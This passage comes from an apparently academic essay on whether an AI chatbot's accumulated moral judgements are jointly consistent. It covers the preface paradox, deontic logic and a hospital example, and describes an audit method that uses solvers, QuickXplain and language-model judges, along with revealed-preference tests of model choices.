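The figure of 0.00004 is also correct only if the adviser's mistakes are independent. If they all came from one faulty principle, they would occur together, and the probability that all 1,000 judgements are correct could be as high as 99 per cent. A language model's mistakes probably cluster to some extent, because they all result from the same training.

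### Probabilities in place of consistency

One response to the paradoxes is to give up all-or-nothing judgements. Richard Jeffrey thought that a rational person needs only degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. The adviser then has no problem, because if her judgements are independent, being 99 per cent sure of each one requires her to be 99.996 per cent sure that at least one is wrong.

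A Dutch book argument supports this standard. Suppose a system is 70 per cent sure of each of J1, J2 and J3, and for each judgement will pay 70 pence for a ticket that returns £1 if that judgement is true. It pays £2.10 for the three tickets. At most two can win, so it loses at least 10 pence whatever the moral truth is. The example shows that the three degrees of belief are inconsistent with one another, even though nobody could settle such bets in practice.

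Probabilistic coherence is no easier to check than consistency, since being certain of every statement in a set is coherent only if the set is consistent. The hospital would also need a rule for turning probabilities into decisions, because being 60 per cent sure of J2 doesn't determine who gets the ventilator. An auditor can then ask whether anyone could follow all of those decisions.

Probabilities are also of little use when duties conflict even though all the facts are known. In *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, Lissia and Sprenger (2024) imagine Laura, a historian who suffers from perfectionism. Her therapist has an excellent record and advises her to put one deliberate mistake in her new book. One mistake among so many claims will hardly reduce the book's value, so she ought to include one. But each claim is important, so for each one she ought to report it correctly.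 If Rᵢ means that she reports claim i correctly, her duties are O R₁, …, O Rₙ and O(¬R₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Rₙ). Agglomeration combines them into a duty to do the impossible. Lissia and Sprenger argue that Laura would face the same conflict even if she knew exactly how the mistake would affect her health and her career.

They propose that two duties combine only if it is permissible to fulfil both. Laura can then combine her duties until she has a duty to report all the claims but one correctly and a separate duty to report the last one correctly. She can't combine these two, because reporting all the claims correctly is not permissible. This avoids the contradiction but doesn't tell her which claim to report incorrectly. Someone who thinks in terms of prima facie duties can say instead that Laura has one final duty, to report all the claims but one correctly, and may choose the exception. On this view,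 her final duties were consistent from the start.

### Is there any reason to be consistent?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that consistency matters in itself. He thinks that what matters for belief is having true beliefs, and in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008) he speaks of the "Myth of Formal Coherence". One of the requirements in dispute is that a person who believes something does not also believe its negation (Daoust 2020). Daoust reports that many philosophers, such as John Broome, are convinced that we ought to satisfy requirements like this but cannot find a satisfactory argument that we should.

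Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, raises a problem called bootstrapping. Suppose a chatbot has accepted J2, which is false, and there is always a reason to be consistent with what one accepts. The chatbot would then have a reason to recommend whatever follows from J2, only because it had accepted a false judgement. Broome can reply that the requirement applies to the combination of judgements, so the chatbot can satisfy it equally well by withdrawing J2. Kolodny answers that not all rational requirements have this form. In his view, the pressure we feel to be consistent comes from the reasons we think we have for particular beliefs and actions. *The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book of that name, attributes to him the related view that rationality consists entirely in responding correctly to reasons, not in coherence as such.

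Auditors can accept all of this. If norms can be true or false, a contradiction is still evidence of a mistake, and auditors have reason to look for mistakes whether or not consistency has value of its own. Kolodny's view does affect how a contradiction should be repaired. Suppose J1 and J3 are true and J2 is false. Withdrawing J3 would make the chatbot's answers consistent, but only one of the two remaining answers would be true, compared with two of three before.

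### Judging case by case

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism rejects the assumption that morality consists of general principles. According to Dancy, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. A particularist would treat J1 as a rule of thumb at most and would not be troubled if the right verdict in the ventilator case conflicted with it.

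This removes some conflicts, but particular verdicts can contradict each other even when no general principle is involved. Each of the six rules for the clinic rota concerns two named nurses, yet the clinic cannot follow all six. Particularism is a greater threat to the argument from like cases, because if any difference between two cases might change which reasons apply, an auditor can rarely be sure that the cases are alike.

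### Finite reasoners

Nobody can check everything they believe for consistency. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer checking a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements. Even if the computer checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, it could not finish the table for 138 independent statements in 20 billion years. If "ought" implies "can", neither people nor machines can have a duty to be fully consistent.

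Modern solvers can often handle far larger sets because they skip most of the lines. A developer can also spend days checking answers that a chatbot produced in seconds. Limited resources therefore excuse conflicts that nobody could reasonably have found, and what counts as reasonable will change as tools improve.

Gilbert Harman, also writing in 1986, thought that when a person finds a conflict in their beliefs and does not know how to resolve it, it can be best to keep the inconsistent beliefs for the time being and avoid inferences that depend on the inconsistency. Makinson similarly suggests tolerating a known inconsistency when the smallest inconsistent subset of the beliefs is large and the conflict would be hard to remove. In the meantime, one should combine the beliefs sparingly, because each conjunction can make the conclusion less probable.

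### Serving people who disagree

A system that serves people with different moral views might be expected to reflect their disagreement. Ajayi and colleagues found that models were less coherent on religion and personal freedom than on protecting life and species. They suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing real disagreements in their training data.

But a system can report that people disagree about age and years of life, or give advice that depends on the user's own view, without contradicting itself.

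Neither answer is enough for an agent that has to allocate the ventilator. Whatever it does, some people will think it wrong, and it cannot divide the ventilator between them. The hospital could have it draw lots, but that is also a single policy that some people reject. Consistency isn't neutral between the parties either, because any repair of J1, J2 and J3 gives up something that one group accepts. This is a good reason to let different communities have different systems, but not to give the same community instructions that it cannot follow.

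### Four weaker demands

None of these arguments shows that every answer a model could give, under every prompt, must be consistent with every other. The argument that correct judgements cannot contradict each other comes closest, but it describes a perfect system and does not establish what to require of an imperfect one. The table compares the demand for full consistency with four weaker demands, assuming that the leave comparisons come from one deployment.

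| Demand | J1, J2 and J3 at one hospital | The 100 leave comparisons | J1 at one hospital, J2 and J3 at another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint consistency | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No small or obvious conflicts | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Consistency within a deployment | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| A consistent core for high stakes | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted if each hospital has its own core |
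| Conflicts acknowledged when pointed out | Permitted until someone points out the conflict | Permitted until someone points out the conflict | Permitted until someone points out the conflict |

The arithmetic behind the preface paradox supports the demand for no small or obvious conflicts, because high confidence in each of a few judgements is incompatible with a conflict among them. A finite reasoner can also meet this demand. Makinson admits that any cut-off for "small" is partly arbitrary, but the system's confidence helps to set one. If a system presents each answer as 90 per cent certain, the paradox is no excuse for a conflict among fewer than ten answers. At 99 per cent, it is no excuse for a conflict among fewer than 100.

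Consistency within a deployment follows most directly from the purpose of advice, because the users of one service are likely to act on its answers together. Requiring it also leaves room for communities to disagree with each other. The requirement is modest for a hospital's rationing assistant, but for a general chatbot with millions of users it is almost as strong as full joint consistency, and the preface paradox and the limits of finite reasoners count against it in much the same way.

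A consistent core would cover a short list of judgements about matters such as rationing, consent and how an agent spends money. The arguments from action and exploitation are strongest here, since mistakes have serious consequences and somebody will certainly act. The preface paradox also has less force against a short list. If a core has 50 independent judgements and each is 99.9 per cent certain, the probability that all are correct is about 95 per cent. The core must include bridge premises such as J3, because without them J1 and J2 would pass the consistency check.

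Acknowledging a conflict when someone points it out is the least demanding of the four, and even Kolodny could accept it, because learning of a contradiction gives a system reason to think that one of its answers is wrong. It is less clear what the system should do next. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one she knows is inconsistent. On that view, the system would have to withdraw an answer at once. Harman and Makinson would sometimes let it keep all the answers, as long as it warned users not to rely on them together. That is hard to defend for J1, J2 and J3, because the conflict is small and the hospital has to act. The system should also check the complaint before accepting it. A user who says that J1 and J2 contradict each other may be assuming J3, and a system that withdrew an answer whenever someone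 alleged a contradiction would let its users decide what it accepts.

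## Auditing accumulated answers step by step

An audit for joint consistency starts with a pile of replies and ends with a list of conflicts that somebody can check and resolve. The auditor has to take seven steps:

1. Choose which replies must fit together.
2. Extract the normative judgements from them.
3. Add the facts and bridge premises that link the judgements.
4. Check whether the whole set is consistent.
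5. If it is not, locate the minimal inconsistent sets.
6. Confirm each conflict with the system.
7. Report the conflicts and every assumption behind them.

Suppose that a hospital runs a chatbot for its staff and wants to audit a month of replies. They contain the six judgements used earlier:

- J1: No patient may get less care because of age.
- J2: The last ventilator ought to go to the patient with more years of life to gain.
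- J3: Giving it to the younger patient on that ground is giving the older one less care because of age.
- J4: A doctor may never lie to a patient.
- J5: A doctor may tell a dying patient with dementia a comforting lie.
- J6: Surgery needs the patient's consent.

### From replies to judgements

The replies come from one deployment and the same staff act on them, so they belong in one set. He and colleagues use the term "scope" for a group of claims that must be consistent as a whole, and a collection can have several. The hospital might define one scope for each department. If one scope lies inside another, the auditor only needs to check the larger one, because every part of a consistent set is consistent. The auditor can also check and repair scopes separately if they share no judgements. Since answers in different scopes may conflict, an auditor who is unsure where to divide them should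 treat them all as one scope, as He and colleagues did in their experiments.

A reply of 300 words may contain only one normative judgement, surrounded by facts, reports of other people's views and suggestions to consult a colleague. For each judgement, the auditor should record the exact wording, any conditions, the version of the model and a link to the full reply. The record should also preserve how strong the judgement is, since "this may be justified" is weaker than "this is allowed", which is weaker than "this is required". An auditor who records all three as duties will create conflicts that weren't in the chatbot's answers. Two people can guard against such errors by extracting the judgements separately and comparing their lists.

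### Facts and bridge premises

In the example, the chatbot supplied the bridge premise J3. Often nobody has asked the chatbot for the classification that links two answers, so the auditor has to look for it. One way is to list everything the judgements forbid and everything they require or allow, then check whether anything on the second list counts as something on the first.

J1 forbids giving less care because of age, J4 forbids lying, and J6 forbids surgery without consent. J2 requires one act and J5 allows another. Checking each act against each prohibition takes 3 × 2 = 6 questions, and the answer to two of them is yes. Giving the ventilator to the younger patient for her extra years counts as less care because of age, according to J3, and a comforting lie is obviously a lie. The auditor should ask the chatbot about disputable classifications and label any premise that came from somebody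 else. The method misses conflicts such as the clinic rota, where no rule requires what another forbids and the conflict arises because there are only three shifts. To find those, the auditor also needs facts about the workplace.

The auditor also has to state the facts because a program that searches for a situation in which all the rules hold may otherwise find one in which nothing happens, such as a hospital with no patients. Here the facts are that there is one ventilator and two patients who need it, a dying patient with dementia who asks a painful question, and a planned operation. When the program reports that a set of rules is consistent, the auditor should examine the situation it found and check that every conditional rule applies in at least one of the cases tested.

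Permissions need a test of their own, since checking whether people can obey every rule would miss the conflict between J4 and J5. Suppose that the duties in a case are O q₁, …, O qₙ, where a prohibition counts as a duty to refrain, and the permissions are P p₁, …, P pₘ. In standard deontic logic, they are consistent under two conditions:

- q₁ ∧ … ∧ qₙ is possible, given the facts and bridge premises. Somebody could fulfil all the duties together.
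- For each permission P pⱼ, pⱼ ∧ q₁ ∧ … ∧ qₙ is possible. Somebody could use that permission and still fulfil all the duties.

The auditor tests permissions one at a time because two permitted acts may exclude each other. A visitor may leave by the front door and may leave by the back, but cannot do both at once. In the hospital example, the duties fail the first test because of J1, J2 and J3. If the auditor sets J2 aside, the remaining duties pass, but J5 fails the second test because nobody can tell a comforting lie without lying.

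### Translating answers for a solver

One way to run these tests is to translate the judgements into logical formulas and check them with a solver. A sound solver makes no mistakes about the formulas, so the main risk is that the formulas do not match what the chatbot wrote.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used this approach to check official explanations against the law. When a California county approves, refuses or changes somebody's food assistance, it must send a notice giving the legal basis. They took 50 cases from a public database of appeal decisions. A language model encoded the eligibility rules in a fixed formal vocabulary, and the facts of each case and the agency's explanation went into a separate part of the system. A solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic then tested whether the rules, the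 facts and the explanation could all be true at once.

If they cannot, the solver extracts an unsatisfiable core, a minimal inconsistent set of constraints, and the system traces each constraint back to its legal provision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla found violations even in explanations that seemed reasonable or complete to human readers. They also point out that a failed check shows only that the explanation does not justify the decision, which may still be right.

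An auditor of a chatbot can use the same tracing. If every formula links to its reply, a core consisting of J1, J2 and J3 leads to three dated replies that the hospital can read. The fixed vocabulary is also useful because, according to research that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla review, language models translate text into logic much more reliably when they have to use a controlled vocabulary. Without one, they often produce formulas that look plausible but are invalid or have drifted in meaning. If one translation uses d for "less care because of age" and another uses a for "age discrimination", the solver treats these as unrelated and misses the conflict. If both use d for slightly different things, it can report a conflict that does not exist.

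### Moral answers in modal logic

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, translated language models' moral answers in this way. They wrote four scenarios. In one, which is close to J5, a mother with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the style of deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the agent's character). They gave all 36 prompts to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

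Human annotators and software agents based on Google's Gemini models translated the 108 answers into formulas of modal logic, which adds operators for necessity, possibility and obligation to ordinary logic. Nokhiz and colleagues then compared, in pairs, the three answers for each combination of model, scenario and theory.

The highest conflict rate they report is 78 per cent, from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where they found a conflict in seven of nine pairs. The conflicts in all the scenarios add up to 19 in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent.

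The first worked example shows a problem with the count. Llama's first answer states that the moral correctness of the choice "depends on the motivations and consequences". Its second answer makes correctness depend on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on considering the long-term effects. Let M stand for "the choice is morally correct", B for "motivations and consequences are the basis of the decision", W for weighing honesty against protection, and E for considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues translate the two sentences as

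M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

where ↔ means "if and only if". Together these imply B ↔ O(W ∧ E). Nokhiz and colleagues observe that B describes a state of affairs while O(W ∧ E) is an obligation, so the two do not mean the same thing, and they count the pair as a conflict.

But two statements can be equivalent without having the same meaning. If M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true, both formulas are true, so a solver would report that the pair is consistent. The translation is also doubtful. In ordinary use, Llama's sentences mean that the right choice varies with certain considerations, just as "the fare depends on the distance" means that the fare varies with the distance, not that there is a fare if and only if there is a distance. Two incomplete lists of considerations can both be correct.

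The other flagged pairs in this group have similar weaknesses:

| Model | Pairs flagged | Reason for the flag | Why this is not yet a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 3 | The answers make correctness depend on different considerations | All the formulas can be true together |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | Two answers have a strict duty-based ethic forbid lying, while a third has Kantian ethics permit this lie | The formulas conflict only if the model accepts that ethic, and all three answers lean towards allowing the lie |
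| Mistral 7B | 2 of 3 | One answer treats honesty as a duty, another as a possible duty, and a third makes the matter depend on personal values | A duty is also a possible duty, and no formula links personal values to whether the lie is allowed |

GPT-OSS-20B's statements about what Kantian ethics implies may be contradictory, and Mistral's answers fit together awkwardly. However, the analysis derives no contradiction from the explicit claims in any of the seven pairs.

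An example about library funding comes closer to a real conflict, but whether it is one depends on how strongly we read the first answer. Llama's answer to one prompt was that giving resources to smaller branches was "morally justifiable" and a "morally correct decision". Its answer to another was that favouring the busiest branches could be considered morally justifiable. Nokhiz and colleagues translate the first answer as an obligation, which rules out the second policy. If the first answer means only that funding the smaller branches is permitted, both policies can be permitted.

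The answers may also differ because the prompts ask about different acts. One of the dementia prompts describes the lie as a breach of duty and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling the truth as rigid and asks the same question about that. The study is still a useful model for publishing an audit, because it prints the answers, the formulas and the reasons for each flag so readers can check them. An auditor who uses its method should count a conflict only if a solver can derive a contradiction, and should then check whether the contradiction remains under a different reasonable translation.

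### A language model as the consistency judge

The alternative is to ask a language model whether the sentences are consistent as a set, instead of using formulas. He and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems that specified the links between statements before checking for conflicts. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's answers and relied on handwritten rules. ConCoRD (2022) used a second model to classify pairs of statements as compatible or contradictory. Pairwise links cannot represent a three-way conflict like the one among J1, J2 and J3, but a model that reads all three at once can detect it without a prior list of links.

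Song and colleagues measured how much better GPT-4o judges the consistency of a set of statements when it reads them all at once rather than pair by pair. They scored it using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on consistent and inconsistent sets. On questions and answers about images, GPT-4o scored 0.57 pair by pair and 0.93 with the whole set. On sets of sentences with subtler logical links, it scored 0.49 and 0.71.

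They also trained a much smaller network for the task. It gives each set S a number E(S), called its energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. For a consistent set C and an inconsistent set I, training reduces the loss

max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α)

where α is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the inconsistent set scores at least α higher than the consistent one. After training, the program classifies any set with an energy above a threshold as inconsistent.

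The network scored 0.99 and 0.98 on the two kinds of set when it had trained on the same kind, but only 0.51 and 0.43 when it had trained only on the other. A program that gave every set the same label could score 0.42, so the network had learned little that carried over. Training on another 100 examples of the new kind raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.67. Neither collection consists of moral judgements, so an auditor using such a network would need labelled sets of norms to train and test it.

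Another drawback of using the energy score for an audit is that Song and colleagues train the network to treat a contradiction as less serious when the set also contains consistent statements. Adding easy answers to an audit could therefore lower the score below the threshold without removing the contradiction. A judge for accumulated answers should report even a single conflict, no matter how many consistent answers surround it.

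### QuickXplain on the six judgements

To locate a conflict, He and colleagues use QuickXplain, a search method that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. They call their whole procedure for finding and removing conflicts QXR.

QuickXplain splits the statements into two halves. It first searches one half for the statements it needs, keeping the other half as background. It then adds only the statements it found to the background and searches the other half the same way. It keeps splitting each half until single statements remain. Keeping a background lets it find conflicts involving both halves that searching each half alone would miss.

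The next table shows the search through the hospital judgements, assuming a judge that makes no mistakes and knows the facts of the case. The first split separates J1, J2 and J3 from J4, J5 and J6.

| Question | Judgements tested | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six | Inconsistent | There is a conflict |
| 2 | J4, J5, J6 | Inconsistent | The search can ignore J1, J2 and J3 for now |
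| 3 | J6 | Consistent | The conflict needs J4, J5 or both |
| 4 | J5, J6 | Consistent | The conflict needs J4 |
| 5 | J4, J6 | Consistent | The conflict needs J5 |
| 6 | J4, J5 | Inconsistent | The conflict does not need J6 |

The search has found the minimal inconsistent set {J4, J5}. QXR now removes a hitting set for the conflicts found so far, which here means J4 or J5. Suppose it removes J4. The other five judgements are still inconsistent, so QXR searches again and finds {J1, J2, J3} after six more questions. It removes one of these and stops, because an earlier question showed that the remaining four judgements are consistent.

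The whole search takes 12 questions if the program reuses earlier answers. Checking every pair would take 15 questions and find only the conflict between J4 and J5.

An auditor of norms should use the program's search for conflicts but not its automatic removal of judgements. With a single scope, QXR finds one conflict at a time, so every judgement in that conflict is an equally good candidate for removal, and the program breaks the tie by a fixed rule. That rule has no moral significance, so it should not decide whether a hospital keeps its ban on lying.

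Removal can also hide conflicts. Suppose the replies also include J7, which allows a comforting lie to a frightened child. Once the program has removed J4, it never finds the conflict between J4 and J7. The auditor can find it by putting J4 back, setting J5 aside and running the search again. More generally, the auditor should repeat the search, removing a different member of each conflict each time, until no new conflicts appear. That may take many runs when conflicts overlap, so the report should state whether the search was complete.

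### How the number of questions grows

If the largest conflict has k members and the set has N judgements, QuickXplain needs a number of questions that grows at most in proportion to k log N. For the complete procedure, He and colleagues prove an upper limit proportional to

I × m × k log N

where I is the number of rounds of search and removal, and m is the number of scopes. The logarithm grows slowly. Going from 100 judgements to 10,000 only doubles log N, while the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to about 50 million.

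No method could do much better when conflicts are small. A set of 100 judgements contains 161,700 groups of three, and any of them might be the conflict. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of possibilities, so every method needs at least 18 questions in the worst case.

The search no longer saves questions when conflicts are large. In the example of 100 comparisons about compassionate leave, every comparison belongs to the conflict. To show that the conflict is minimal, the search has to establish for each comparison that the other 99 are consistent, which takes at least 100 questions. Larger collections can also need more rounds, because they usually contain more conflicts. And a question about 10,000 judgements takes a lot of work to answer, since the judge has to read them all.

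### What QXR achieved on factual claims

He and colleagues tested QXR on sets of about 30 factual claims built from two fact-checking datasets. Each VitaminC set had 24 to 32 claims, with two to six planted contradictions. The FEVER sets combined true claims and evidence with up to eight claims that the evidence refutes, and the same claim could belong to several conflicts. A third test used RAMDocs, a collection of search results that support incompatible answers.

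For comparison, they gave each model the whole set and asked for a consistent selection of claims. They scored both methods on precision, the share of the kept claims that belong to the best consistent selection, and recall, the share of that selection that the method kept. Low recall means the method threw away valid claims.

| Test and judge | Direct: precision | Direct: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
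|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 | 0.617 | 0.975 | 0.957 |
| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.654 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| VitaminC, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.995 |
| FEVER, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.990 | 0.901 | 0.978 | 0.947 |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.962 | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.854 |

QXR's main advantage is that it keeps more of the valid claims, as the result for Sonnet 4.5 on VitaminC shows. When asked directly, the model removed nearly all the contradictions but also discarded 38 per cent of the valid claims, which He et al. call over-pruning. With QXR, it discarded only about 4 per cent. On a smaller sample, direct judging still usually discarded more valid claims than QXR, even when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave worked examples. For an audit, this suggests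 asking the model only whether a group of judgements is consistent and letting a search program find which ones conflict.

For Opus 4.6 on VitaminC, the rise in recall from 0.574 to 0.968 may overstate the benefit of the search. When asked directly, the model had a precision of 0.654, lower than the roughly 0.86 expected from choosing claims at random, since about 24 of every 28 claims in these sets could stay. It had to return the full text of every claim it kept, so the low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong form rather than poor judgement about contradictions.

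On FEVER, direct judging by Opus 4.6 beat QXR on both measures. On RAMDocs, Sonnet 4.5 kept more valid claims with QXR but also more contradictory ones, and its combined score was slightly lower. The search is worth running mainly when the judge cannot sort out the whole set in one attempt.

These experiments support only part of an audit of norms, because all their claims are descriptive. The planted pairs in VitaminC also provide little evidence about conflicts like the one among J1, J2 and J3. Song and colleagues include some conflicts among three statements, but these too are descriptive. Nokhiz and colleagues study moral answers, but compare them in pairs and use prompts written for the study. None of these studies takes the norms that a deployed system has accumulated and checks them as one set.

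### When the judge makes mistakes

QuickXplain's guarantees assume that the judge makes no errors. A judge that answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has only a 54 per cent chance of getting all 12 questions about the hospital right. At 99 per cent accuracy per question, the chance rises to 89 per cent.

If the first question wrongly gets the answer "consistent", the auditor never starts the search. This risk is greatest on the first question because it covers the whole set, and language models become less reliable as the number of claims grows. As a precaution, the auditor can divide the set at random into smaller batches, check each one, and repeat with new divisions. If a set of 300 judgements contains one conflict among three of them, and the auditor divides the set into three batches of 100, the chance that all three land in the same batch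 is about 11 per cent. Over 20 random divisions, which take 60 questions, the chance that this happens at least once is about 90 per cent. For a conflict among six judgements, like the clinic rota, the chance over 20 divisions is only about 7 per cent. Sorting the judgements by topic would probably bring the six rules together much sooner.

If the judge wrongly calls a set of judgements inconsistent, QuickXplain can return a false conflict or the wrong members of a real one. For example, the judge might assume J3 even when it is not in the set being checked, and therefore call J1 and J2 inconsistent. QuickXplain would then return {J1, J2}. The hospital would conclude that it has to give up J1 or J2, and would not learn that it could keep both by rejecting J3.

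The auditor can guard against this by rechecking every conflict after the search. For a conflict with k members, this takes k + 1 questions: one about the whole group, to confirm that it is inconsistent, and one about each smaller group that leaves out a single member. For J1, J2 and J3, that means asking about all three and then about each pair. The judge should also state any premise it has assumed.

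Repeating a question in the same words helps little if the judge repeats its mistake. He and colleagues asked each question only once and used settings that reduce random variation. They suggest combining different models as judges and having the judge give a probability of inconsistency, so that the program can ask again when the probability is close to the threshold. An auditor can also reorder and rephrase the judgements.

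To measure the errors, the auditor can plant test cases among the real answers. Some should be known conflicts, and others should be sets known to be consistent but that look suspicious, such as J1 and J2 without J3. The planted conflicts should vary in size, because a judge that finds every contradictory pair may still miss conflicts among three answers. If it finds only 15 of 20 planted conflicts of that size, the auditor should expect that it also missed some real ones.

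### Confirming a conflict with the system

Even a confirmed conflict among recorded judgements may come from one unusual sample or a badly worded reply, so the next step is to put the case to the chatbot again several times, in different words.

Asking the chatbot whether its answers contradict each other is a weak test. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o related questions about cause and effect, such as whether carbon dioxide increases or decreases the number of polar bears, each in a separate query. A program with fixed rules found that 49 per cent of the resulting sets of answers were inconsistent. When GPT-4o checked its own sets, it recognised only 39 per cent of the inconsistent ones and wrongly judged 20 per cent of the consistent ones to be inconsistent. The small trained network recognised 55 per cent of the inconsistent sets. GPT-4o is an old model, but an auditor should still test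 whether a newer one recognises its own contradictions rather than assume that it does.

A question about a concrete case is more informative. For J4 and J5, the auditor could describe a dying patient with dementia who asks for her late husband, and ask whether the doctor may tell her that he is on his way. The chatbot might respond in several ways:

- It may forbid the lie, which amounts to withdrawing J5.
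- It may allow the lie and explain that J4 was a general rule with exceptions. The conflict then came from an overstatement, and the hospital can correct J4.
- It may deny a bridge premise, for example by claiming that going along with a patient's belief is not lying.
- It may give different answers in different runs, in which case the auditor should report the shares.
- It may keep both judgements when the auditor shows them side by side, which is the clearest evidence of a real contradiction.

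The auditor should also tell the chatbot that some consistent sets of answers are contradictory and see whether it agrees. If it often does, its admissions of contradiction in the real cases are weak evidence that those answers conflict.

### The report

A total number of conflicts is little use to the hospital, because staff need to know which advice they cannot rely on. For each conflict, the report should quote the original replies, state the facts and premises that create it, and list what the hospital could change. The results for the example might look like this, with invented figures for the repeated questions:

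| | Ventilator | Comforting lie |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | J1, J2, J3 | J4, J5 |
| Facts assumed | One ventilator, two patients with the same chance of survival | A dying patient with dementia asks a painful question |
| Source of the bridge premise | The chatbot (J3) | The auditor: a comforting lie is a lie |
| Disputed principle of logic | Obligations do not conflict | None |
| Response to the concrete case, 30 runs | Rejects J3 in 16, rejects J2 in 14 | Allows the lie in 28, forbids it in 2 |
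| Possible changes | Withdraw J1, J2 or J3 | Withdraw J5, or add an exception to J4 |
| Status | Unresolved | Probably an overstatement in J4 |

The hospital can correct J4 by changing the chatbot's instructions. It has to choose a ventilator policy itself, because the chatbot has no settled position and the search cannot supply one. Until it does, it could have the chatbot refer questions about rationing to a senior doctor.

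The report also needs to include how many replies and judgements the audit covered, how many questions the chatbot refused, how many judgements belong to at least one conflict, and how well the judge did on the planted cases. These figures matter most when an audit finds no conflicts, because the judge could have missed them all. "No conflicts found" is less useful to the hospital than "no conflicts found among 400 judgements, using a judge that detected 19 of 20 planted pairs and 15 of 20 planted groups of three".

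## Tests of patterns across related cases

Researchers can test consistency by designing a family of related cases that differ in known ways. They ask the system for only a choice on each case, then check whether a single policy or ranking could have produced all the choices. Unlike an audit of accumulated answers, this test doesn't require them to extract judgements from replies, find the premises that link them, or translate anything into logic, because each choice is already a judgement and the design of the cases links the judgements.

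### Cycles, reversals and revealed preference

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Suppose a chatbot would give the last ventilator to Ann rather than Ben, to Ben rather than Carla, and to Carla rather than Ann. If these answers are meant to express a single ranking of the patients, they form a minimal inconsistent set, because no ranking fits all three, but removing any one answer leaves two that fit some ranking.

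When a tester compares every pair of options and the model always prefers one of the two, checking groups of three is enough to detect whether its preferences contain a cycle. Any longer cycle contains two options that are not neighbours in it, and the model's preference between those two always completes a shorter one. If the tester skips some pairs, a cycle of four or more can exist without any cycle of three.

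Monotonicity requires that a verdict or preference not switch back and forth as one morally relevant quantity increases. For example, a chatbot violates it by giving a ventilator to the younger of two patients if she would gain 20 more years of life than the older one, denying it to her if she would gain 25 more, and giving it to her again if she would gain 30 more. The chatbot may change its verdict once, at some threshold, or never.

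The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends the idea of a cycle to choices from larger sets. Economists use it to test whether a person's purchases could come from stable preferences. Someone who buys x when y would have cost no more has revealed a preference for x over y. Let xₜ be the purchase at time t, pₜ the prices then, and pₜ·x the total cost of x at those prices. Then xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, and strictly so if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ. GARP rules out any chain in which x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃ and so on up to xₙ, while xₙ is strictly revealed preferred to x₁.

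For example, a clinic might let a purchasing agent spend up to £2,000 a month on one piece of equipment, while prices change from month to month:

| Month | Monitor | Bed | Pump | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £2,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 | Monitor |
| February | £3,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | Bed |
| March | £1,000 | £3,000 | £2,000 | Pump |

In January the agent could have bought the bed and saved £1,000, so it strictly prefers the monitor to the bed. By the same reasoning, it prefers the bed to the pump in February and the pump to the monitor in March. Any two months fit a single ranking, as January and February fit the order monitor, bed, pump. But all three months together form a cycle, which violates GARP.

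This agent would pass a test that compared its purchases two at a time. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed such a test in 1938. It is now called the weak axiom, and it forbids only pairs of choices that directly contradict each other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950, and Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains it. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. GARP is therefore a test of joint consistency in which a utility function that explains every choice takes the place of a situation that makes every statement true.

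### Do coherent values emerge with scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether each of 23 language models had a single underlying ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". To reduce the number of questions, they used a program to select the pairs likely to be most informative. They asked about each selected pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

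They then fitted a model of random utilities to the choices. It treats the value of each outcome as varying around an average μ with variance σ², and predicts that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average value, the prediction is 50 per cent. If their averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, it is about 84 per cent. When such a model predicts the choices well, they look like the work of one ranking plus some noise.

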